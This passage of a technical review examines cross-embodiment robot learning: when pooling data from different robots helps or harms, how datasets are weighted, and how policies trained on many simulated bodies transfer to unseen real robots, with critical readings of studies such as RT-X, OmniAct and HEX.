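*Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, February 2026) made this comparison with 16 simulated walking robots: nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. Each robot supplied the same amount of data, a million recorded time steps. The policy received a description of each robot's body, including its size, mass and link lengths, so it should have been able to tell the robots apart. Confusion between robots is therefore not the obvious explanation for any harm.

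Their main method, implicit Q-learning, estimates from the recorded rewards how good each action was and imitates the better actions more strongly. With recordings from fully trained controllers only, the average return was 63.35 for one shared policy and 63.30 for 16 separate ones. (The return is the total reward for an attempt, mostly for walking at the commanded speed.)

The researchers then used a dataset in which 70% of the steps came from early in the controllers' own training, before they walked well. The average return was 37.57 for the shared policy and 39.42 for separate ones. That is a small loss, but individual robots changed enormously:

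| Robot | Legs | Return, trained alone | Return, trained with all 16 | Average gradient cosine with other robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.76 | 52.39 | 0.102 |
| Badger | 4 | 15.98 | 40.53 | 0.118 |
| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 14.46 | 40.05 | 0.118 |
| Unitree A1 | 4 | 14.55 | 27.38 | 0.114 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.00 | 47.81 | 0.070 |
| Robotis OP3 | 2 | 102.63 | 98.25 | 0.103 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.47 | 6.00 | 0.097 |
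| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.93 | 0.86 | 0.088 |

Abe and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to conflicting gradients, based on several findings. Negative cosines between robots' gradients became more common as they added poor data, and as they expanded training from three similar four-legged robots to all nine, then to all 16 robots. Robots with similar bodies tended to have better-aligned gradients, with a correlation of 0.63 across all pairs. A robot's gain or loss from shared training also had a correlation of 0.815 with its average gradient cosine.

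The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Abe and colleagues calculated it only for the six robots whose return had changed by more than 10 points. Returns rose for four of these, all four-legged, and fell for the other two, both two-legged. Over all 16 robots in the published results, the correlation is just under 0.3. ANYmal B had the lowest average cosine of any robot but lost almost none of its return, while H1 lost nearly all of its return with a cosine equal to the average for all robots. The rise in negative cosines is also hard to interpret, because poor recordings probably make gradients noisier, and noise alone pushes the share of negative cosines towards one half.

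When the experiment was repeated with another learning algorithm, TD3+BC, H1 and G1 again lost almost all of their return. Four other robots lost more than 10 points, and no robot gained as much as 10. Go2 had gained a lot in the main experiment, but with TD3+BC it scored 51.97 alone and 52.18 in the shared policy. Its earlier gain therefore seems to depend on how badly implicit Q-learning did when trained on Go2 alone. The harm to H1 and G1 is a more reliable result because it appeared with both algorithms.

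To reduce the conflict, the researchers sorted the robots into four groups by comparing graphs of their torsos, joints and feet, then updated the shared policy from one group at a time. On the poor data, this raised the average return from 37.57 to 51.98. But grouping also meant four policy updates per batch instead of one. With the same number of updates and the same amount of data but no groups, the average was 44.20, so nearly half of the improvement came from updating more often on smaller batches.

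The remaining eight points or so suggest that grouping similar robots helps if similarity is measured the right way. Random groups gave 38.73. Sorting the robots by type, mainly by their number of legs, gave 34.45, which was worse than not grouping them. Abe and colleagues suspect that these broad categories miss what affects the gradients, such as the placement of the motors and the distribution of mass.

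They also tried PCGrad, which changes the gradients directly. When two gradients have a negative inner product, it removes from each the part that opposes the other. On the two datasets with 70% poor data, PCGrad raised the average return by only 7%, compared with 34% for grouping. One would expect it to work much better if opposing gradients were the whole problem. Conflict between gradients is probably one cause of the losses, but these experiments don't show that it is the main one.

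It is also unclear how much of this applies to VLAs. Developers train them mostly on demonstrations by competent operators, which are closer to the expert recordings that caused no harm when shared. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports no significant penalty from training on several robots' datasets together rather than on each one separately.

### RT-X and model size

In 2023, *Open X-Embodiment* reported a different pattern on real robot arms. It trained two models on data from nine kinds of arm and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. The models were RT-1-X, with 35 million parameters, and RT-2-X, with 55 billion, which started from a vision-language model pretrained on web data.

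On five small datasets, the small model gained from the extra data. RT-1-X did better than the method of the laboratory that had recorded the dataset in four of the five cases, and its average success rate was 50% higher than that of the same network trained on each dataset alone. Where a robot already had a large dataset, the result was different:

| Robot and test site | Small model, that robot's dataset only (RT-1) | Small model, all data (RT-1-X) | Large model, all data (RT-2-X) |
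|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google Robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same architecture, so the middle column shows negative transfer of 3 to 19 points. The researchers concluded that the small model was underfitting, meaning it was too small to fit all the data. Unaligned action formats may also have contributed. A robot with few recordings can gain on balance even from a model that fits it imperfectly, because it would otherwise have very little to learn from, whereas a robot with many recordings has less to gain. The two-armed ALOHA robot in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* had many recordings, and simply adding other robots' data appeared to be less effective for it.

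RT-2-X recovered the losses, but the table doesn't show that size was the reason. RT-2-X also had web pretraining, and the table has no 55-billion-parameter model trained on one robot's data. Other tests on the Google Robot did include that comparison. For skills that were absent from the Google Robot's own data but present in the WidowX data, the large model succeeded in 75.8% of attempts after training on all the robots and 27.3% after training on the Google Robot alone. Leaving out the main WidowX dataset reduced the 75.8% to 42.8%. In tests with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, the scores were 61% with all the robots and 62% with one, so data from other arms did no visible harm to a model this large.

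The clearest evidence on size comes from two versions of RT-2-X that differ only in their number of parameters. The one with 5 billion scored 14.5% on the borrowed skills and 30% in unfamiliar settings, while the one with 55 billion scored 75.8% and 61%. But larger models tend to be better at most things, including controlling a single robot. To show that size reduces the harm from variety, an experiment would have to train a small and a large model on one robot, train another of each on all the robots, and give all four the same test. The RT-X results come close but use different tests for the small and large models.

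Larger size helped, and so did a short history of images, which raised the 5-billion-parameter version's score on the borrowed skills from 14.5% to 44.4%. Earlier images may reduce ambiguity by showing the model how the robot responds to commands, but they also help in other ways, such as by showing how objects are moving.

A more recent test has a similar limitation. *Transformer Transformer* (2026) trained controllers with 11.6 million and 63.6 million parameters on 25 variants of a two-armed mobile robot. After the same number of training steps, the larger one came closer to the conventional controller used as the ideal. But each of its steps requires more computation, and with the same total computation the smaller one could have trained for 5.5 times as many steps. The paper leaves that comparison for future work.

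A model's total parameter count can also be misleading, because in many VLAs only a small part of the network produces the actions. According to *Being-H0.5*, this part is often too small to handle very different bodies, and performance drops when developers add them to the training data.

### Unequal amounts of data

Abe and colleagues gave every robot the same amount of data. Real collections are very uneven, and this can make both mechanisms worse. With ambiguity, the prediction moves towards the robot with the most recordings. With opposing gradients, that robot has the most weight in each step. A training mixture minimises

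Σ α_i L_i

where L_i is the average loss on dataset i and α_i is its weight. If α_i is proportional to size, the largest datasets dominate, even when their demonstrations are poor. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) shows that this biases a policy towards the behaviours that are most common in the data, and considers equal weights as a simple remedy.

Equal weights also cause a problem, because training then has to repeat the smallest datasets many times. As a compromise, *GreenWAM* (2026), which describes a foundation model for robotics, samples most of its robots in proportion to the square root of the amount of data. If one robot has 10,000 recorded tasks and another has 100, proportional sampling draws 100 examples from the first for every example from the second, while square-root sampling draws ten. The developers also give the two robots they plan to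 use a share of the samples well above their share of the hours of data.

*ProMix* (Sima, Xue and Guo, 2026) uses a small model to set the weight of each dataset. It gives more weight to datasets where the model's loss is further above that of a reference model, because a high loss alone may just mean that the demonstrations are noisy. In the paper's example, no model can get below a loss of 0.90 on dataset A. On dataset B, the model's loss is 0.60 and the reference model's is 0.50. Choosing by the highest loss would put all the weight on A, where nothing can improve. ProMix gives more weight to B, where the gap is 0.10, than to A, where it is 0.

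They tested this on 9,500 real recordings from Open X-Embodiment, transferring the weights to models with up to seven billion parameters. Compared with equal weights, the average success rate rose from 68.4% to 76.2%, and the rate on the worst dataset rose from 51.4% to 68.5%. Without the reference model, the worst dataset's rate was 14.3 points lower. The datasets differed in tasks and surroundings as well as in robots, so the gain does not come purely from handling different bodies. Still, a developer who sees one robot do badly in a shared model has reason to try other data proportions before concluding that the robots are incompatible.

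Reweighting has limits. In the earlier example with a cosine of −0.5 and gradients of equal length, the model improves on both robots only if neither has more than twice the other's weight. If one robot has ten times as much data, square-root sampling still gives it about 3.2 times the weight, so the model gets worse on the other robot.

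## Does training on many bodies prepare a model for a new one?

To control a robot that isn't in its training data, a model must have learned how the right command depends on the robot's body. A good fit to other robots isn't enough, and the model can't learn this dependence from any single robot's data.

To move a gripper 5 cm at the end of a straight arm of length r metres, the joint that swings the arm has to turn by about 0.05/r radians, which is 0.1 for a 50 cm arm and 0.0625 for an 80 cm arm. A model trained only on the shorter arm learns to turn the joint by 0.1 radians, which would move the longer arm's gripper 8 cm. If the model instead trains on both arms, receives the length as an input and fits a straight line relating the turn to the length, it moves the gripper 5.3 cm on a 65 cm arm, which is nearly right, but only 1.5 cm on a 120 cm arm. Training on more lengths would bring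 the model closer to the true curve, but it would probably still do better on bodies between its training bodies than on bodies outside their range.

Researchers measure this by training models on different numbers of robot bodies and testing them on robots left out of training. Few laboratories own dozens of different robots, so most of these experiments use simulation.

### A thousand walking robots

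Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, wrote a program that generated 1,012 walking robots: 348 humanoids, 332 with four legs and 332 with six. The program started from a template for each type and varied the number of knees per leg (from none to three), the lengths of the thigh and calf (from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original), the overall size and how far the knees could bend. They set aside 20% of the robots for testing.

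The researchers first trained a separate controller for each robot by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. This took about five days on 160 graphics processors. A single network with 2.1 million parameters then learned to imitate these controllers from about two billion recorded time steps. The network receives a description of every joint, including its position, axis, limits and maximum torque, and can handle any number of joints with the same weights.

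The researchers trained versions of this network on between 5% and 100% of the available robots and tested every version on the same unseen robots. Within a single type, the reward as much as doubled when the share rose from 5% to 100%. Four-legged and six-legged robots stopped improving at about 100 training bodies, whereas humanoids were still improving at 278, the most available. Humanoids are harder to balance, which may be why they needed more examples. With all three types together, the average reward rose from 18 with about 40 training robots to nearly 30 with about 800.

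Each robot contributed the same amount of data, so more robots also meant more data. To separate the two effects, Ai, Dai and colleagues kept only 5% of the robots and recorded more from each. Performance levelled off at about four times the original amount of data. The other 760 or so robots therefore supplied something that more recordings of the 40 they kept could not, at least for walking.

The test was fairly easy, however. The same program generated both the training robots and the unseen ones, choosing from a short list of values for each part, and the unseen robots were held out at random. Most of them probably resembled a robot in the training set, differing only in, say, foot size or knee range. Mass distribution, joint damping and motor type did not vary within each type of robot, and every robot walked on flat ground.

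### A few humanoids, without extra data

*H-Zero* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used existing humanoid designs instead of generated ones. It trained walking policies on one to five robots, with the same total of 8,192 simulated copies and the same number of training rounds each time, so adding a robot increased the variety of bodies but not the amount of data. The score is the share of each attempt that a robot completed, where 1 means it lasted to the end.

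Their average score on unseen robots rose from 0.20 with one training robot to 0.81 with four. But a robot leaves the test group when it joins the training set, so the averages cover different robots. The test group also included four-legged robots standing upright on their hind legs. When one of these, the Unitree A1, joined the training set, the score of the similar Go2 rose from 0.15 to 0.99, which lifted the average a great deal. The picture changes if one averages only over the seven humanoids that no version trained on:

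| Training robots | Average score on the same seven unseen humanoids |
|---|---|
| H1 | 0.27 |
| H1, N1 | 0.75 |
| H1, N1, GR1 | 0.81 |
| H1, N1, G1 | 0.78 |
| H1, N1, G1 and the four-legged A1 | 0.80 |
| H1, N1, G1, GR1 and the four-legged Go2 | 0.73 |

Nearly all of the gain came from adding the second robot. Scores for individual robots also varied erratically. One humanoid, the Adam Lite, scored 0.85 with three training humanoids and 0.17 after the A1 was added. Because only one score was published per combination, it is hard to tell whether the A1 caused the drop or whether a repeat of the training would have given a different result.

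Controlling more joints made transfer worse. The standard policy, which controls 12 leg joints, scored 0.78 on the same seven humanoids. The score fell to 0.63 when the policy also controlled the waist, and to 0.53 when it controlled all 32 joints. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the larger action space and to a reward that provides little guidance for the upper body. Each extra joint is also another way a new robot can differ from the training robots.

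More surprisingly, their policies that received a description of the robot's masses, dimensions and motors scored 0.33 on the seven humanoids, compared with 0.52 for policies trained without one. The best arrangement, at 0.78, gave the description only to a second network that evaluates the policy during training. Giving it to the policy probably lowered the score because the descriptions of three robots form three separate clusters, even after some random variation. The policy can then use them to tell the robots apart without learning what difference a longer leg or a heavier torso makes. Descriptions should be more useful when there are enough bodies to fill the gaps between clusters.

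### Gaps between the training bodies

The size of these gaps also mattered in *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (Spraggett, 2025), which taught small simulated humanoids to stand up after a fall. Success on one unseen robot, the Wolfgang, rose from 37% with one training robot to 86% with four, then dipped slightly with six. Training on three deliberately different robots, with none in between, gave at most 16% success on either of the two test robots. Spraggett concludes that the training bodies need to cover the range without large gaps. The policy received no description of the body, which may have made it harder to generalize across gaps.

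In *FunGrasp-Zero* (2026), a policy did better on unseen robot hands after training on a more varied set of hands. When trained on two similar hands with many joints, it succeeded in 55% of attempts. Replacing one of them with a simpler hand raised this to 76%, and training on two hands of each kind raised it to 86%. This result and Spraggett's both fit the arm-length example. Most other hands may fall between a complex hand and a simple one, whereas Spraggett's test robots apparently fell in too wide a gap between the three training humanoids.

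*GOTT* (2026) tested policies on versions of the Allegro hand with some finger links removed. A policy trained on the normal Allegro and two other hands succeeded in 72.1% of attempts, almost exactly as often as policies trained on each altered version. A policy trained only on the normal Allegro succeeded in 17.2%. *DexFormer* (2026) compared training on 25, 50 and 100 hands while keeping the total at 25,000 episodes, and found that training on more hands improved grasping with unseen hands.

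### OmniAct: 800,000 simulated arms

*OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to arms on a far larger scale. Its program generates each arm from a random seed, choosing the links, joints, limits, motor behaviour, masses and appearance. Of these arms, 84.4% collide with themselves and 97.5% of the rest can't reach ordinary grasping positions, so only about one in 250 passes both checks. Arms with eight joints pass about 40 times as often as arms with six, so the checks favour more flexible designs.

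A planner then attempted two tasks with each arm in randomly generated simulated rooms. The tasks were picking up objects, placing them, and opening or closing things. The researchers kept only the successful attempts, about 35%, which left 1.03 million trajectories, or 2,740 hours, from about 800,000 arms. The planner computed each motion for the specific arm instead of copying one standard grasp, so some arms approach an object from above and others from the side.

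#### A graph of joints in each camera's frame

OmniAct is a network with 400 million parameters. Besides camera images and an instruction, it receives a graph that describes the arm:

1. Software calculates where each joint, each fingertip and the working point of the gripper are in space, using the arm's geometry and its current joint readings.
2. It converts these positions into the coordinate frame of each camera. For a joint, it also supplies a second point along the axis, which shows the network which way the joint can turn or slide.
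3. Each entry in the graph also contains the current joint reading, measured from the middle of the joint's range, and the type of joint. The network also receives the number of steps along the arm between any two entries.
4. The network outputs a change of position for every joint and a change of pose for the end effector. Both contribute to the motion. The network predicts 31 steps, and the robot executes eight before it receives a new prediction.

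Suppose an elbow is 20 cm to the right of a camera and 80 cm in front of it. If an engineer redefines the robot's base frame by rotating it 15 degrees, these distances stay the same, so the input avoids one of the mismatches that hurt other models. But someone has to measure each camera's position and orientation. A two-degree error in a camera's orientation shifts the calculated position of a joint one metre away by 3.5 cm.

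The graph also makes joint commands easier to share between robots. The network's third output, for example, controls the joint described by the third entry in the graph, which includes where the joint is and how it moves. Joint commands let the model set the posture of the whole arm, whereas with end-effector commands, software on the robot determines it.

#### Results on unseen arms

Fan and colleagues tested OmniAct in 2,000 simulated episodes where neither the arm nor the scene had appeared in its training data. It succeeded in 63.0% of them, compared with 17.8% for π0.5. Much of this gap has little to do with new bodies, since the tested version of π0.5 scored only 28.2% even on a simulated Franka, an arm it had learned from in real recordings.

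The Franka arm is a better test of OmniAct itself. OmniAct scored 69.1% on it without training on any Franka data, while MolmoBot, a model specialised for that arm, scored 63.0%. This suggests that data from thousands of invented arms can replace data from a real arm if its design is well within the range of the invented ones.

The researchers also trained reduced versions and tested them on the unseen arms:

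| Version | Success on unseen simulated arms |
|---|---|
| Full OmniAct | 63.0% |
| Half of the arms (about 400,000) | 56.5% |
| One eighth of the arms (about 100,000) | 36.2% |
| All arms, no graph | 57.9% |
| All arms, no graph, wrist camera only | 21.1% |

The second and third rows can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of data, because no version had fewer arms but the same number of trajectories. There are only about 1.3 trajectories per arm, so removing seven eighths of the arms removes roughly seven eighths of the trajectories, along with many of the scenes and object positions. The training schedule stayed the same, so the smaller versions also repeated each trajectory more often.

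Given the walking experiment and *DexFormer*, the variety of bodies probably explains part of the 26.8-point loss. It is unclear how much, because an arm also has to cope with different objects and rooms, and walking on flat ground involves neither. A cleaner test would compare training on 130,000 trajectories from 100,000 arms with training on the same number from 10,000 arms.

Removing the graph lowered success by only 5.1 points. The best competing system in the main test also scored 57.9%. It had the same training data and camera views but no graph, so its result and the fourth row appear to be the same comparison, not independent confirmations. The network can apparently infer most of the necessary information about the body from the images and joint readings. The views from outside the arm mattered much more, as removing them lowered success by a further 36.8 points.

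#### Two real arms

Fan and colleagues then ran the policies on real arms, with 20 pick-and-place attempts on each and no fine-tuning of OmniAct:

| Policy | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Same training data, no graph | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MolmoAct2, in a version trained for each type of arm | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

The OpenYAM is a light arm with a 76 cm reach, shorter than that of almost 99% of the generated arms, and its joints are softer than those of about 97% of them. Its fine-tipped gripper was also new to every policy.

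The difference of three successes on the Franka could easily be chance, but the 13 to 0 result on the OpenYAM is unlikely to be. Fan and colleagues infer that training on many bodies is enough for arms that resemble them, while the graph lets the policy work on an arm at the edge of the range. This makes sense, since a network that estimates the body from images has to rely on resemblance, whereas the graph contains the geometry directly. But the evidence comes from one arm and one type of task. A stronger test would be to sort the 2,000 simulated episodes by how far each arm is from its nearest training arm. If they are right, the benefit of the graph should grow with that distance.

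OmniAct's lead over MolmoAct2 is less certain. If both policies were equally good, a gap of six or more successes in 20 would occur about one time in nine. But OmniAct at least kept up with MolmoAct2, which was trained on real recordings of this type of arm.

OmniAct also changed its strategy to suit the object and the arm. On the OpenYAM, it gripped a cube from above but turned the gripper parallel to the table to pick up a knife lying flat. For an object at the limit of its reach, the shorter Lite6 arm approached from the side, while the OpenYAM reached the same distance from above. These are individual observations without success rates, but they are consistent with a policy trained on demonstrations that suited each arm.

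### Variety in real robot data

Real datasets contain far fewer bodies. Yang, Glossop and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Cross-Embodiment Learning for Manipulation and Navigation*, tried to make up for this by using radically different bodies. They trained one policy on 18 datasets from robot arms, mobile robots and cars, and gave it each task as a picture of the goal. Moving left shifts the image in the same way for an arm with a camera on its wrist and a wheeled robot with a camera on its front. The researchers therefore rearranged the axes so that a command meant roughly the same direction in each camera's view.

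Adding navigation data to the training set raised a robot arm's average success on five table-top tasks by 20%. The gain was largest when the arm picked an unfamiliar object out of clutter, where success rose from 20% to 55%. Without a goal picture, the navigation data raised success only from 40% to 45%. The navigation data therefore probably taught the policy to judge where it was relative to a goal, a skill that depends little on the body. Arm data improved navigation by 5–7%, which Yang and colleagues say could be variation between test runs.

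Yang and colleagues had mixed results on new robots. Their policy flew an unseen drone to its goal in 95% of attempts, but a policy trained only on navigation data did equally well. Their policy also controlled Mobile ALOHA, a mobile robot with arms, which drove to a table and moved an egg onto a plate in 50% of attempts. They describe this robot as "similar but novel", and the training data did include demonstrations from a ViperX arm, the same make of arm that Mobile ALOHA carries. For the arms themselves, they had to record 400 demonstrations over eight hours, because policies at the time needed data from the target arm to succeed at all.

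Kareer and colleagues tested whether variety in pretraining helps a model learn from an unfamiliar body, here a human one. They pretrained versions of a VLA on increasingly varied robot data, then fine-tuned each with and without recordings of people doing the test tasks. The recordings didn't help versions with no pretraining or a quarter of the variety, but they clearly helped those with three quarters or more. For the version with the most varied pretraining, the recordings raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar kitchen from 32% to 71%, and accuracy at sorting eggs by colour from 57% to 78%.

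Kareer and colleagues attribute this to variety in scenes, tasks and embodiments. But the steps from 0% to 100% changed only the scenes and tasks, all recorded on the two types of robot used in the tests. Only the last step added other robots. That step further improved the use of human data, but it also added data, and each score comes from only 20 to 40 attempts. The experiment is good evidence that varied scenes and tasks help, but weaker evidence that varied bodies do.

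In plots of the model's internal representations, human and robot recordings formed separate groups without pretraining, and the groups overlapped with more varied pretraining. This fits the idea that the model had begun to represent a hand and a gripper as doing the same thing, but the overlap doesn't show that this shared representation caused the better scores.

### From simulated bodies to real robots

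The simulated experiments suggest that training prepares a model for a new robot when the training set includes similar bodies, and that a large number of bodies helps mainly by making this more likely. Bohlinger and Peters (2025) provide a good test of this on hardware in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*. They trained a walking policy on 50 robot designs and varied the sizes, masses and motors throughout training, which produced up to ten million different bodies. They then trained versions with one design left out and tested them on that robot.

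Two four-legged robots walked well, even when people pushed them or pulled on their legs. One of these, the Silver Badger, has a spine joint that no other robot in the set has. The Booster T1 humanoid walked forwards and sideways but regularly fell when it turned or walked backwards. The policy for the H1 humanoid was too unstable to use on the real robot. After Bohlinger and Peters put the H1 back into the training set, it walked well in every direction.

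The policy from Ai, Dai and colleagues trained on only about 800 bodies, yet it did walk on a real H1, on a flat laboratory floor. A few hundred of those bodies were humanoids built around a template partly inspired by the H1. The team excluded the template from training, but the closest training robot differed from the H1 by only a few centimetres at each joint and about 10 cm in height. This closeness may be only part of the reason the policy succeeded where training on millions of variations on other robots had failed, because the two projects also used different training methods.

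A developer who has a computer model of the new robot can add it to the simulation, as Bohlinger and Peters did. Training for unseen bodies is more valuable when the robot doesn't exist yet or when its body changes. Ai, Dai and colleagues limited one knee of a real Go2 to 20% of its normal range, and the robot walked with a stable limp without retraining. The robots they generated for training had included some with equally limited knees.

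Training on many bodies can also give a model a good starting point for a new robot, even if the model can't yet control that robot well. On real humanoids, the H-Zero policy was jittery and drifted off course before fine-tuning. In simulation, 500 rounds of fine-tuning on the Booster T1 gave about the same reward as 50,000 rounds of training from scratch.

Adding a few more arms to a pool of real recordings is unlikely to bring the same benefit. In OmniAct's simulation, the researchers know every arm's geometry and every camera's position, and each command has a consistent meaning. Real datasets have mixed coordinate frames, unrecorded controller settings and a few dozen kinds of robot at most. To learn how the command depends on the body, a model trained on them has fewer bodies to work with and less reliable information about each one.

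The simulated results suggest that it would be useful to measure how far a new robot is from the training set before running a model on it. Fan and colleagues did this for both of their real arms. The Franka was closer to its nearest training arm than most generated arms are to theirs, while the OpenYAM was farther from its nearest training arm than almost 99% of them. Without the graph, the policy succeeded 11 times on the Franka and never on the OpenYAM.

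## Which data from other robots help most when the budget is fixed?

A simulator can supply hundreds of thousands of arms, but a laboratory with real robots has limited operator hours. It can use them to collect data on the target robot, in new scenes with a robot it already owns, or on another kind of robot. Most experiments can't show which is best, because the more varied datasets are usually also larger. A few studies hold the amount of data fixed or change the sources one at a time.

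### Pairing demonstrations across robots

In *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026) fine-tuned the pretrained π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per task from a target robot and a fixed amount of data from other robots. Half of each training batch came from the target robot. In simulated kitchens, they separately tested three differences between robots: camera viewpoint, scene appearance, and the morphology of the arm and gripper.

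They also varied how they chose the other robots' data. "Targeted" data filled gaps relative to the target robot, while "diverse" data covered a wide range. In unpaired data, the robots did the same tasks independently. In task-paired data, two robots handled the same objects from the same starting positions. Trajectory-paired data also required similar movements. To find these pairs, software shortened each recording to 50 time steps, stretched or compressed time to line up the grippers' motions relative to the object, and picked the closest match.

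| Data added to the 50 target demonstrations | New viewpoint | New appearance | New morphology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% | 24% |
| Unpaired, targeted | 45% | 48% | 24% |
| Unpaired, diverse | 64% | 54% | 28% |
| Task-paired, diverse | 68% | 62% | 48% |
| Trajectory-paired, diverse | 70% | 68% | 64% |
| Same amount of extra data from the target robot | 75% | 75% | 75% |

For differences in viewpoint, unpaired diverse data gave 29 of the 40 points that extra target data would have given. For differences in morphology, unpaired data gave only 4 of a possible 51 points, while trajectory-paired data gave 40. Increasing the number of source robot types from two to ten raised success only from 24% to 28% without pairing, and from 62% to 64% with paired trajectories.

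The model trains by ordinary imitation, and the loss doesn't identify which demonstrations form a pair, so pairing must help through what the recordings have in common. If a Franka and a UR5e pick up the same mug from the same place, any difference between their commands comes from the robots. If the mug and its position also change, the model has to separate the effect of the body from the effect of the scene, and it may learn a shortcut instead. Changes in viewpoint are easier to handle, probably because this model outputs joint commands, and moving a camera doesn't change which joint command is correct.

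Yang and colleagues also conclude that targeted data work better than diverse data for morphology, but their results don't support this. With paired trajectories, targeted data scored 62% and diverse data 64%, a difference within the margin of error.

Extra data from the target robot did best in all three tests, beating the best data from other robots by 5 to 11 points. The budgets were also less equal than they look, because they count only the demonstrations used in training. To find enough matching pairs, the researchers recorded 50 more trajectories per robot in each of three extra scenes, then kept only some of them. The discarded recordings hardly matter in simulation. With real robots, the researchers avoided much of the waste by staging the same scene for both robots, but staging also takes time.

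The researchers then compared their recipe with a large unpaired collection, an equal mixture of eight Open X-Embodiment datasets. In simulation, replacing part of this mixture with trajectory-paired data raised success by an average of 19 percentage points across four tasks and two target arms. The largest gains, 30 and 35 points, were on the task of turning a mug upright. On real robots, the average gain was 22.5 points according to the paper's abstract and 23.3 points across the six published comparisons. For example, success at putting a pen in a cup rose from 50% to 75% when the source robot was a WidowX and the target was a Franka.

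The paired demonstrations also matched the test tasks and cameras more closely than recordings from other laboratories did, so these gains don't come from pairing alone. A fairer control on real robots would have been unpaired demonstrations from the same laboratory. The simulated experiment in the table includes such a control, so it is better evidence that pairing helps.

Paired data can also make an existing dataset more useful. On other robots, policies trained only on BRIDGE, a public dataset of WidowX recordings, failed every attempt to put a strawberry in a pot or stack blocks. Adding paired data raised success to 75% and 65% in a toy kitchen, and 50% and 40% on a wooden table. Success was higher on the strawberry task, probably because its motions were closer to those in the paired data.

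### One robot in many scenes

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining needs more than one kind of robot. They pretrained RDT, a model designed for data from many robots, on a million trajectories from one kind of two-armed robot, the AgiBot G1. They compared it with the public version, which was pretrained on Open X-Embodiment's 2.4 million trajectories from many robots. They then fine-tuned both versions for three other robots: a simulated Franka, a simulated pair of ARX arms and a real Cobot Magic.

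On the Franka, the version pretrained on many robots did slightly better than the single-robot version with 125 demonstrations per task, equally well with 250, and worse with more. On the ARX arms, the two performed about equally with little fine-tuning data. On the Cobot Magic, with 100 demonstrations per task, the single-robot version averaged 0.43 out of 1 and the many-robot version 0.38. The single-robot version was better on four of five tasks but clearly worse at folding shorts, where it scored 0.48 against 0.65. The difference between the averages is no larger than its standard error, so the two versions did about equally well on the real robot.

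The datasets in this comparison differed in both quality and amount. Skilled operators recorded AgiBot World with one camera arrangement, and its developers checked the results, whereas Open X-Embodiment combines datasets that many laboratories recorded in their own ways. But Open X-Embodiment had the advantage of including data from Franka arms and from the simulator used in the test. Shi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, which seems right, because it shows that a model can adapt well to robots absent from its pretraining data. Testing whether the variety of robots hurt the model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment would require comparing equally careful recordings, in equal amounts, from one robot and from several.

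Another experiment in the same paper did hold both the robot and the amount of data fixed. The researchers pretrained AgiBot's GO-1 model on a tenth of AgiBot World, chosen in three ways, and tested it on four real tasks:

| Pretraining data, all from one kind of robot | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| A tenth of the scenarios, such as kitchen counters or dining tables | 0.33 |
| The tenth of the tasks most relevant to the test | 0.36 |
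| A tenth of the episodes from every task | 0.46 |
| The whole dataset | 0.58 |

Choosing a varied tenth of the dataset instead of a narrow one added 0.10 to 0.13, about as much as going from the varied tenth to the whole dataset. A team can get this kind of variety by moving the robot it already has to other rooms and giving it other tasks.

Some variety was unhelpful even in data from one robot. Operators perform the same movement at different speeds, so the same scene can lead to action chunks that cover different distances. Adjusting the recordings to make speeds more consistent raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain that using 2.5 times as much pretraining data would have given.

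*Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) also found that data close to the target helped more. In a two-armed simulation, training on many tasks from the test setting gave 38% success at opening a laptop and 39% at lifting a pot, compared with 20% and 18% after large-scale pretraining on other robots. The paper attributes the lower scores to low-quality samples and mismatched action spaces, so this comparison too reflects data quality as much as differences between robots.

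Results differ when developers add sources without holding the total fixed. In *EgoX*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with human recordings, then added data from other robots, and finally added the target robot's recordings of other tasks. Average performance in unfamiliar conditions improved with each addition. Data from other robots improved performance in familiar conditions for five of six combinations of task and robot. The target robot's recordings of other tasks improved performance in unfamiliar conditions for all six, which again suggests that a robot's own data are valuable even when they show a different task.

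In *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026), adding more data sources made the result worse. Pretraining on standard public datasets gave 77.3% success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. Adding other real-robot data lowered this to 73.8%, and adding simulated data lowered it to 72.1%, although every dataset used relative end-effector commands. All three still beat the 66.9% from training from scratch. The two studies may have found opposite trends because Niu and colleagues recorded all their data themselves and expressed positions in a common set of coordinate frames, while this study pooled data from many origins.

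### Humanoid data that helped and data that harmed

Which robots a developer adds can matter more than how many. *VLAFlow* (2026) found that the effect of robot pretraining depended heavily on the source of the data, and Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *HEX*. They pretrained a VLA for humanoids on different sources, then fine-tuned it each time on the same 100 demonstrations for a TianGong 3.0 robot. The robot had to pick up a basket from a bed, turn, walk to a table and put it down.

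| Pretraining data | Successes in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| The team's own data (two TianGong models and the wheeled TianYi) | 12 |
| Unitree G1 | 12 |
| Unitree H1 | 0 |
| AgiBot, a wheeled humanoid | 0 |
| Leju humanoid | 0 |
| Own data and G1 | 12 |
| Own data and AgiBot | 7 |
| Own data and H1 | 0 |
| All sources, with more weight on the better ones | 13 |

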